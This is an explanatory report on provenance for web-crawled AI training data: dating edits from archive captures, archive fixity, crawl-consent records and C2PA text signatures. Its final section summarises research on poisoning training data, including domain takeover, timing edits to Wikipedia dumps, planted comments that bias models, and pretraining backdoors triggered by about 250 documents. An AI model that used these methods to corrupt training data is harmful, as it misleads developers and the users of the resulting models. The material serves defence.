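In the hospital's case, the February capture has *must* and the March capture has *should*, so the edit happened in the 35 days between them. If the edit was equally likely at any moment in that interval, a guess at the midpoint will be wrong by about 9 days on average (a quarter of the interval) and 17.5 days at most (half of it). Weekly captures would reduce the average error to less than two days.

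The captures can't show how many edits took place. The hospital might have tried a third wording for a week in February and then dropped it. Even two identical captures don't rule out a change that the publisher reversed before the second one.

A Last-Modified header gives the server's date for a page's latest change, which may help narrow the interval. Thompson found the header in only about 17% of successful responses in Common Crawl's August 2019 crawl, and in the same share of a sample from the autumn 2023 crawl.

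When a page has a Last-Modified header, the header often gives the time of the crawler's visit. Thompson compared the header time with the crawl time for 7.4 million pages fetched on two days in September 2023. The two times were identical to the second for 53% of the pages and within three seconds of each other for 70%. Servers probably generated these pages when the crawler requested them, so the header recorded that time and not when the text was last edited. Another cluster of headers differed from the crawl time by a whole number of hours, which suggests that those servers reported local time as if it were universal time.

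These figures suggest that only about 5% of responses (30% of 17%) had a header that could date an earlier edit. The true share may be even lower, because a new advertisement or page template can also update the header.

Thompson discarded about 0.1% of the dates because they were in the future or impossibly early. The same time, 04:29:37 on 24 April 2005, appeared on 378,330 entries. In the 2019 crawl, these came from more than 31,000 domains, many of them Russian or Ukrainian. Thompson suspected a fault in Common Crawl's data collection, but the organisation's staff had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

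Dates inside a page's code can also appear out of order. The code of Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) gives a last-modified time 16 minutes before the publication time, perhaps because an editor finished the article before its scheduled release. A provenance record should keep and label all these dates, but only the capture time should set the limits of the interval.

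Common Crawl may not have captured a page both before and after an edit. Thompson and Tong (2018), in *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?*, cite an estimate that the crawls of April 2014 and April 2017 shared only 7% of their addresses and 0.8% of their page contents. By Thompson's figures, the overlap between the 2019 and 2023 crawls was less than 0.4%. Crawls a month apart are likely to share more, but a developer that needs to date edits to a particular page should schedule its own visits.

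### Whether archived pages stay the same

Public archives also have problems with fixity. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021), by Aturban and others, draws on a study of 16,627 captures from 17 public archives. Researchers loaded each capture in an automated browser 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019 and saved the result each time. An archived page should not change, so the digests of each capture's saved results should have matched.

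Aturban and others reported in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023) that 88% of the captures produced more than one digest. About one in six of those produced a different digest every time.

The digests covered images, style sheets and other parts as well as the main page, so one image that failed to load was enough to change the result. The 88% figure therefore doesn't mean that archives had rewritten that share of their pages. Archives also add banners and change links to point to other archived pages, and Van de Sompel and colleagues had already warned that a replayed page may differ from the original for these reasons. The study shows that a digest of a replayed page is a poor test of fixity, but it gives no rate for changes in wording.

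During the study, four archives that held 1,981 of the captures moved to new web addresses without leaving a way for software to find the new addresses. The researchers never found 20 of those captures again, and another 517 came back with a different capture time, status code or original address. An archive's address is therefore weaker evidence than a stored copy, because both the address and the date attached to it can change.

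The parts of an archived page can also come from different dates. An archive may have saved the main page in January and an image in April, and it combines them when someone views the January capture. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel, 2015) found that at most 17.9% of the pages studied were complete and made up of parts that had existed together.

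If the hospital's page displays the policy from a separate PDF that the archive first saved in April, the January capture will show the April rules under a January date. The developer should record a separate capture time and digest for any file that contains part of the text. This matters less for photographs, since one from the wrong month does little harm to the record of a policy.

A developer should download the original bytes where an archive offers them. The Wayback Machine, for example, can return a capture without the archive's banner or altered links. A digest of these bytes is more likely to match the one from the crawl. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) notes that a digest from the time of a crawl should not be expected to match a digest of the replayed page.

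The same paper notes that an attacker who can alter an archive's pages can probably also alter the digests stored beside them. It proposes publishing the digests in a small file on the web and asking several independent archives to capture that file, so that an attacker would have to change all the copies. A developer can do the same with its own records, in addition to using signatures and trusted timestamps, which offer stronger proof. The developer's own WARC files should be the main copy, with public archives as independent support.

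### Publishers that block the Internet Archive

That support became harder to find in 2026. In January, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that the New York Times, the Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun to restrict the Internet Archive. By May, Nieman Lab had counted more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limited how the Archive could access and preserve their stories. According to Techdirt, many of those sites belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper companies: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

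The publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the Archive as training data without asking or paying. Karl Bode of Techdirt thinks this worry is legitimate for small independent outlets with tight budgets, but suspects that large owners care mainly about paywall income.

The Internet Archive replies that it already restricts bulk downloading and works with Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, to monitor automated visitors. It has also partnered with two journalism organisations to teach newsrooms to preserve their own work. The programme started with 33 outlets and aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027. More than 200 journalists have signed a petition supporting the Archive. One of them, who covers three counties in New York State, relies on the Archive for stories from local papers that have closed.

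Publishers and the Archive both have a case. The Archive's limits make mass copying harder, but a publisher can't easily check how well they work. Blocking the Archive closes one possible route for copying a publisher's articles, but also removes the independent copy that could reveal a silent edit. AI developers helped cause this conflict, which now makes the history of their own training sources harder to check.

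The count covers news sites, and individual news articles rank low among the sources that shape a model's values. The loss would be more serious if companies began to block archives from saving their terms of service, or if AI developers began to block them from saving their guidelines. A gap in an archive does not prove that a page disappeared, because the publisher may have blocked the crawler while the page stayed online.

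### Recording what the site allowed

To interpret such a gap, a developer needs the site's crawling rules from the time. Most of these are in robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, and owners can change it at any time. Many owners also set conditions in their terms of service, which are written in ordinary legal language that a crawler can't readily follow.

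*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and others, 2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supplied three large training sets. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions put at least 5% of all tokens in one of those sets, C4, completely off limits, including at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The two often disagreed, so a developer that saves only robots.txt can miss a prohibition in the terms.

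Restrictions on crawlers have since tightened further, at least among news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and others, in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found that the share of reputable news sites that barred at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. The share among misinformation sites was 9%. Crawlers that obey these rules will therefore lose access to a larger share of reputable sites than of misinformation sites.

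A site's current crawling rules don't reliably show what it allowed in the past. C4, for example, comes from an April 2019 crawl, years before most of today's restrictions on crawling. Many of the sites in it now forbid crawling, but that doesn't show that they forbade it in 2019.

Common Crawl stores robots.txt files separately from pages, which makes it possible to check what a site allowed when it was crawled. Thompson counts about 90 million retrievals of these files in the autumn 2023 crawl. The WARC format has a field for the robots.txt policy that a crawler followed. For each capture of an important source, a developer should save the robots.txt file and the terms of service. The developer should also record the crawler's name, because the same robots.txt file can allow a search engine's crawler and block an AI company's.

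These records also help explain why a dataset contains an old version. If the hospital had blocked the developer's crawler in late February, the last capture would still have *must*, and every later dataset built from those captures would repeat it even though the live page had *should*. From a robots.txt file saved at the first refused visit, the developer could tell why the captures stopped and that its latest copy of the policy might be out of date.

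## Establishing who published a text and whether it was altered

A digest can show that a stored file is unchanged, but not who wrote the text or when. Anyone who can rewrite the file may also be able to replace its digest. Digital signatures can connect a text to its publisher, and trusted timestamps and public logs can provide evidence of its date.

### Signatures, timestamps and public logs

A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a text, a program computes the text's digest and uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone with the public key can test the signature against their own copy of the text. The test fails if one character of the text has changed or if the signature was made with a different private key.

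A valid signature shows that the signer had a particular key, but not that the key belongs to, say, a hospital. Evidence of ownership usually comes from a certificate, in which a certificate authority states who owns a public key. Whoever checks the signature has to decide which authorities to trust. Someone who steals the hospital's private key can sign documents in its name until the authority revokes the certificate.

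A signer can put a false date in a document, so the date needs separate evidence. To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends a digest of the document to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the text. Like a capture time, the timestamp shows only that the text existed by that time. Timestamps also keep old signatures useful after a certificate expires, because a checker can confirm that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. A developer can timestamp the digests of its own captures, even when the publishers sign nothing.

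A public append-only log makes it harder to hide a signature. Without one, a publisher could sign two different texts as "version 3" and show them to different readers. The log's operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. In the usual design, a program computes a digest for each pair of entries, then for each pair of those digests, and so on until a single digest covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this final digest. To prove that an entry is in a log of two billion, the operator needs to supply only about 31 digests, because each round of pairing halves the number of digests. Anyone who saved an earlier final digest can also check that the old entries are still there and unchanged.

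Software publishers already use such logs. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and has an entry in a public log run by Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The entry links the package's digest to the exact revision of the source code it was built from. A developer could log each version of its guideline document in the same way. The log would help expose a stolen key only if someone regularly checked it for entries the developer hadn't made.

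### Signed web archives

A crawler can't produce a publisher's signature for an unsigned page, and even a full recording of its connection to the site doesn't prove to anyone else what the site published. The crawler can use a secure website's certificate to check that it has reached the right server. But the server and the crawler then protect the page with keys that they both hold, so the crawler could have forged the messages it recorded.

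Archives can sign their own captures. Webrecorder, which makes open-source archiving tools, has a signing scheme for WACZ, a format that packs WARC files and an index into one file. The creator of a WACZ file can sign it with the certificate for their web domain and add a trusted timestamp. The signature shows who made the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Readers still have to trust the creator to have saved the page honestly, so matching captures from two independent archives are better evidence than one signed capture.

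### What a C2PA manifest contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, produces the most developed standard for signed histories. The coalition designed it mainly for images, audio and video, but recent versions also cover text. C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 on 5 January, and Fastly's *C2PA support enhancements available for all Image Optimizer customers* identifies version 2.4 as the latest.

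Under the standard, a file's history consists of one or more manifests. Each manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as its creation time and the edits made to it. A claim lists these assertions with a digest of each, and a signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, its digest no longer matches the one in the claim, and if they change the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid.

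One assertion holds a digest of the file, which the standard calls a hard binding. A manifest inside a file can't include its own bytes in that digest, so the assertion lists a range of bytes for the checker to skip. In C2PA's example, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. A dishonest signer could use a wide range to leave part of the text out of the digest, so the standard allows the range to cover only the manifest and descriptive metadata.

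A soft binding helps people find a manifest that has become separated from its file. It can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint also matches near-duplicates, so for text it could lead people to the manifest of the wrong version. They can then use the hard binding to check whether the manifest fits the exact file.

When a program edits a signed file, it keeps the existing manifest and adds a new one, which refers to the old manifest and includes its digest. The newest manifest is the active one, and only its hard binding should match the current file. Older manifests contain digests of the earlier versions but not their wording. An editor can remove an old assertion, for example to protect someone's privacy, but the new claim must declare the removal.

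To validate a file, a checker works through these steps:

1. Find the active manifest and read its claim.
2. Verify the signature, and look up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.
3. Verify any timestamp, and check whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
4. Recompute the digest of each assertion and compare it with the claim.
5. Check the manifests of earlier versions.
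6. Recompute the digest of the file and compare it with the hard binding.

A file can pass some of these checks and fail others. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes a sample report in which the signature and file digest are valid but the signing certificate is untrusted. Such a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the checker has no good reason to believe the name on the certificate, since anyone can make a certificate with, for example, a hospital's name on it.

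A trusted signature may not identify the author either. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware created the manifest, such as the company that made the editing program. The group defines an additional assertion that lets people and organisations prove they control a digital identity and state their role in making the file. A developer that wants to know who published a text should look for this assertion.

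### Signing web pages and plain text

Version 2.4 has three methods for text, which Encypher's software implements:

| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes | What the file digest covers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page (HTML) | In a script element in the page's head, or in a separate file that the head links to | The page without the script element, or the whole page including the link |
| Source code, Markdown, XML and similar files | In a visible block inside a comment or at the top of the file, containing a link or the manifest itself | The file's bytes without the block |
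| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end | The text without those characters, after Unicode normalisation |

Text extraction discards the head of a web page early on, so a signature stored there won't reach a training set unless the developer saves it separately. According to the documentation for *c2pa-html*, a program by WritersLogic, the standard's preferred method is to link to an external manifest. A crawler that saves only the page will then miss the manifest.

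The digest for a web page covers every byte exactly as stored. *c2pa-html* warns that a publishing system or delivery network can break the binding by rewriting quotation marks or collapsing spaces. Adding an advertisement to the page would also break it. A hospital that wants a lasting signature on a policy would do better to sign the policy as a separate file, such as a PDF.

The plain-text method is more fragile. It represents each byte of the manifest with one of 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally specify which form of the preceding character to display. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes in UTF-8. The manifest can survive copying and pasting, but a pipeline that removes invisible characters, as CORTEX does, will delete it. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, also by WritersLogic, the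 standard reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

The people who maintain Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, have also objected. Constable and Hadley (2026) wrote in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* in January that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that violates the Unicode standard. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of its fragility, security and conformance, after which the committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA. In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software display misplaced selectors as missing characters, because attackers can use them to hide instructions. If Unicode adopts the proposal and software follows it, thousands of empty boxes could appear at the end of a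 signed text.

In the draft *Content Binding*, Condrey (2026) rejects hidden characters for a similar reason: software can't tell them apart from an attack by their structure. Condrey instead favours visible markers around the signed text, which the email-signing standard OpenPGP has used for decades. Visible markers or a separate signature file seem safer for a plain-text manifesto, since readers and crawlers can at least detect that a signature exists.

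### A manifesto signed twice

Suppose the hospital's doctors publish a manifesto on medical AI as a web page on 3 March 2026. It includes the sentence "An AI system *must* tell patients when it is unsure." They sign the page with a manifest in its head, an identity assertion and a trusted timestamp. On 9 June they change *must* to *should* and sign again, keeping the first manifest. Four copies later reach a developer, which trusts the doctors' certificate:

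| Copy | Result of the checks | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| March page with its manifest | All pass | The doctors signed *must*, and the text existed by 3 March |
| June page with both manifests | All pass | The doctors signed *should* by 9 June, and had signed an earlier version by 3 March |
| June page on which someone has changed *should* back to *must* | The signature passes, but the file digest fails | This is not the page the doctors signed in June |
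| March page without its manifest | No manifest found | The copy alone gives no evidence of its author, date or integrity |

A developer with only the March copy can't tell that the June version exists. The June copy shows that there was an earlier version, but the developer can't read the old sentence or see which word changed unless the doctors described the edit in an assertion. A developer with both copies can compare the wording directly.

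The failed digest on the third copy doesn't show what changed. Someone may have altered the doctors' position, or a publishing system may have reformatted the page. To find out, the developer needs an intact copy.

The developer may still be able to identify the fourth copy. The March manifest, which is also stored inside the June page, contains a digest of the March page without its script element. The developer can compute the fourth copy's digest and compare it with that one. The two will match if someone removed only the script element, and a match shows that this is the page the doctors signed in March. The comparison wouldn't work on text extracted for a training set.

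A forger could also sign the unsigned page as a new work. If the forger has a certificate from a trusted authority, the copy will pass every check under the forger's name. The doctors' earlier timestamp would then be their best evidence that they had the text first. The doctors could also have signed the June page as a new work and left out the March manifest, so a history with one entry doesn't prove that there was only one version.

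### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on the manifesto doesn't make its statements about medical AI true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and C2PA (2025) acknowledges that a file's provenance may be incomplete.

The signature also doesn't show that the doctors still hold the view. If they renounce the manifesto in August, both versions will still pass the signature check. The doctors could ask the authority to revoke their certificate, but revocation applies to the key, so it would affect everything else they had signed with it. The developer has to check the live site or a version list to learn whether a later version exists. A signed list with an expiry date would be better than an undated one, because nobody could present an old copy as current for long.

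The checking software can also miss a problem and give a file the wrong verdict. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) describes fixes to an early C2PA module for Drupal, a popular system for running websites. A developer should therefore record the checker's name and version with its result, and keep the original file so that it can repeat the check.

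Some authors have good reasons not to sign their work. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her C2PA-enabled software asked for her name, email address and country during installation. Someone who writes a political manifesto faces the same risk. If developers favoured signed texts in training, they would favour institutions and people who can safely give their names.

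### How much web text is signed

No one has published a figure for the share of web text that has a C2PA manifest or any other digital signature. The share is probably tiny, since the C2PA standard didn't support plain text until version 2.3. C2PA reports about 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure covers all media and doesn't measure how many files they sign.

Most of the visible adoption involves images and video. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, and Fastly now preserves manifests when it resizes customers' images. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial on some British government content.

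Laws on AI-generated content may increase the use of provenance tools. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, and Masnick reports that Anthropic has added a watermark to text from its models. Such a mark can show that an AI system helped produce a text, but doesn't by itself identify the publisher or the version. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, from the AI Content Disclosure Community Group, proposes simple labels for web authors to declare their use of AI, without a signature to back them up.

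A developer that accepted only signed sources would currently have almost nothing to train on, so it makes more sense to check and save signatures where they exist and rely on timestamped captures for everything else.

### The case for shared infrastructure

A signature on the original page is of little use if later datasets lose it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that authenticity, consent and provenance need a common system. They describe the existing tools as a patchwork. Many don't work together, and few are widely used. C2PA and watermarks attach information to individual files, while opt-out tools let creators state how others may use their work. Documentation standards describe datasets, and libraries collect those descriptions.

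The problem is worst when one team combines hundreds of datasets from others. The doctors' signature might be in the original page, their terms for AI training in a separate register, and the licence in a dataset's documentation. Without a shared format, the team may lose all three. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Data Provenance for AI* describes an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. The audit found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 68% of them and had error rates above 50%.

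Longpre and colleagues also point out that developers can't reliably make a trained model forget a text, so getting the records right before training is important. They want creators to tag their work, developers to document their data in a standard form, and regulators to set minimum requirements. One obstacle is that a company that discloses its data may be more likely to be sued, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments consider legal protection for companies that disclose.

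Their case is strongest for large merged datasets, where no single developer can recover what earlier teams discarded. It is weaker for the few sources that matter most to a model's values, because a developer can sign and log its own guideline document, and timestamp its copies of a platform's terms, without waiting for anyone else.

Most of the new infrastructure since 2024 has been for establishing authenticity. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, describes a new programme that tests products against the C2PA standard and publishes a list of those that conform. Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) explain in *Content Credentials & the C2PA* that assertions about identity and permission for AI training now belong to a separate group. Creators can state their terms in a signed file, but the signature can't force a crawler to read or obey them.

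C2PA now has methods for signing web pages and for signing trained models in the ONNX and SafeTensors formats, but none for the WARC files that store crawled pages. The open-source program *c2pa warc* can add a manifest as the last record in a WARC file, but this is only a proposal, according to its documentation. Until the coalition adopts a method, a developer can sign a list of its WARC files' digests, have the list timestamped, and store each page's manifest, if it finds one, with the page.

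## Protecting a crawl against text planted or changed to mislead it

Because publishers sign so little web text, a crawler usually has to store whatever a server sends, and the sender may no longer be the original publisher. Data poisoning means putting material into a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. Researchers had studied its effects for over a decade, but most assumed that the attacker could already alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so, both of which depend on changing a page at the right time.

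### Pages swapped after a dataset lists them

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the content again. Maintainers publish lists because storing the content would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions.

When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can take over the name and every address under it. The new owner can then send different content to everyone who later downloads the dataset from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and later users see different content at the same address.

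In each of ten datasets that researchers studied, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images, a share large enough to poison models in earlier experiments. When the researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images changed how a model labelled a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

New datasets are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the team bought some lapsed domains and logged the requests without sending any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

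A developer that trains on Common Crawl's stored pages avoids this weakness because it receives the content along with the addresses. But a developer's own list of important sources is also a list of addresses. If a medical association dissolves and its domain lapses, the address of its code of ethics could later lead to someone else's text under the same title.

Maintainers can defend against changed content by publishing a digest of each item when they first collect it. The user's software computes the digest again after downloading and discards anything that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues warned maintainers, who then added SHA-256 digests to six datasets: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Following their advice, *DataComp* (2023) also provided digests for CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with captions. CommonPool's users run a script that downloads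 each image from its original address, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), so they need the digests to detect swapped images.

Some newer datasets still lack digests, including MMC4-FF, OBELISC and the image list from Falcon RefinedWeb, which all appeared after the first version of the paper. Digests also help only if the download software checks them. Two older collections of face images, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had digests, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each could verify them. Carlini and colleagues therefore added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

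### Why strict digests reject harmless edits

Even resizing a picture changes its digest. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M images from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Rejecting every image whose digest had changed would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, almost all of them probably harmless.

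A perceptual hash is more tolerant of small changes, because it gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. But an attacker can design a harmful picture that keeps the same fingerprint, so the hash offers little protection.

Text has the same problem. A strict digest check rejects a text in which only a typo has been corrected, but a similarity threshold loose enough to accept that correction would probably also accept the hospital's change from *must* to *should*.

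How a developer should respond to a mismatch depends on the source. In a collection of billions of pages, the developer can discard the changed item and lose very little. If the source is a guideline document or a set of terms the developer has adapted, the developer should find out what changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, recommends both approaches. Users should discard downloads that fail the check, while maintainers should periodically fetch their sources again and either remove changed items or flag them for review.

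A digest also can't detect changes made before the maintainer computed it. If someone had already planted false text on the page, the digest will protect that text from later correction.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on a dump, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia releases at regular intervals. If a bad edit is live when the dump software copies the article, it stays in that dump even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues studied the English dumps in 2022 and found that the software copied articles on a public schedule and in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict roughly when it would reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand. They call this frontrunning.

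"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates from 18 months of editing history that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in one dump. The study did not involve editing Wikipedia. The estimate ignores the blocks and rate limits that Wikipedia places on suspicious editors, so a real attacker would probably reach far fewer articles. It also allows only one attempt per article, though someone targeting a single article could try repeatedly. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one.

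One defence is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep a bad edit alive for the whole process. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. If the copying lasted 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single bad edit would be about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The other defence is to delay the dump and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Of the edits they eventually reverted, volunteers caught about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding each article for a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of these edits that reaches the dump from about 50% to 10%.

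Neither defence stops an edit that reviewers mistake for a good one. Articles with few regular editors may need a longer delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the dumps.

These methods don't transfer easily to an open crawl. Common Crawl has no editors to revert bad changes and no trusted original to compare with, and a publisher may legitimately rewrite a whole page overnight. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim only if many separate sites agree on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the same advice, and also advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid it until there is better infrastructure for establishing trust.

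Agreement between sites is a poor way to check a policy, though. The hospital's own page is the authority on its rules, but after the March edit, a check for agreement would favor the January version that ten law firms had reposted.

### Comments planted on other people's pages

An attacker can plant text on someone else's page if it accepts comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They worked only on copies of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl crawl, replacing real comments with planted text and then processing the pages with the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3.

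They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training set is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Out of 100,000 pages, about 3,400 have comments, 2,440 still contain the planted text after extraction, and 134 reach the training set. The filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text, such as the page's language. Real comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

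The result is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data, so it is not negligible. It could be too high, because many sites have spam protection that the stored pages don't reveal, or too low for an attacker who chooses pages likely to pass the filters. Text planted in advertisements doesn't reach the crawl, because advertisements load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run.

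Graf and colleagues then trained models of five sizes on data with planted text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured brand in new comparisons, where 50% means no preference. The table shows results for three of the sizes when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Clean data | Planted text | Clean data, after post-training | Planted text, after post-training |
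|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Before post-training, the planted text raised the preference by about 19 points in models of every size. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. About 7 points remained in the smallest model and fewer than 3 in the largest.

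That is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue. Larger models were also easier to influence when planted text made up only 0.001% of tokens. The effect before post-training was 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same share gave it 20 times as many planted tokens.

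The experiment tested brand preferences, which are much narrower than values, but someone could use the same method to plant arguments that hospitals should share records without asking. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Ordinary persuasive prose, the kind most likely to affect a model's values, is therefore hard to remove this way.

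Graf and colleagues suggest several defences. Extraction software could separate comments from the main text, and filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare captures of a page over time and flag new comments. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate posts.

Removing every comment from a crawl would also remove much of the public argument about AI. Removing comments from a tracked policy page doesn't have this drawback, because the publisher didn't write them and they aren't part of the policy.

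### Why a backdoor is not a change of values

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens.

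The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. An attacker wants this difference, because developers are unlikely to find the backdoor with tests that don't include the trigger. By contrast, a model that values patients' consent should favour it in many situations, including ones its training data never described.

Changing that kind of general tendency may take far more text. Even Tice and colleagues' millions of misalignment documents made no difference on held-out questions before post-training. Neither team tried to measure how many pages it takes to change a model's values, so the figure of 250 isn't an estimate of that.

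A backdoor can still undermine a model's values in particular conversations. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack required poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, which is harder for an outsider to reach than the open web.

The main uncertainty about the pretraining attack is whether it lasts. Further training on clean text weakened one type of backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether any would survive realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether planted web text can still trigger an action by an agent after all the later training. It also cites work by Bouaziz and others in which the trigger never appears in the training text, so a developer can't rely on searching its data for strange phrases. Souly and colleagues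 recommend filtering data before training and testing for backdoors afterwards. If a test reveals one, provenance records can help the developer find related pages from the same source.

### Pages generated for crawlers

Some people plant misleading text openly, to resist the use of their sites for AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of tool these people use. A tarpit traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. A data-poisoning service gives the crawler text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

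In Common Crawl's crawls from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. A maze built with a tool called Nepenthes supplied 495 of them, a blogger's home-made maze 55, and a service called Poison Fountain 14. The tools' own developers ran all three, so the count is weak evidence of how many ordinary sites use such tools. The count is also a minimum, because it excludes another 4,353 generated documents that Common Crawl had stored from two sites run by the developer of a third tool. The team left these out because no Reddit post in its data had mentioned the sites.

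Together, these are a tiny fraction of Common Crawl's archive, and very few are likely to reach a training set. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl captured that page in early 2025, so it is not among the 564.

The filters did not reliably catch the errors. Human annotators found at least one error in 68% of a sample of Poison Fountain's documents, but a standard code filter kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of text kept ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three pipelines, mainly because they treat the format of technical documents differently. Zhang and colleagues trained no models, so they did not test whether any of this text would change a model's behaviour.

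Digests don't help much here, because Poison Fountain generates new text for each request. Zhang and colleagues identified its pages from the addresses in Common Crawl's records. When someone discloses such a site, a developer that keeps the address of every document can find the site's pages the same way and remove them. If deduplication has deleted the address, the developer has no simple way to find the pages.

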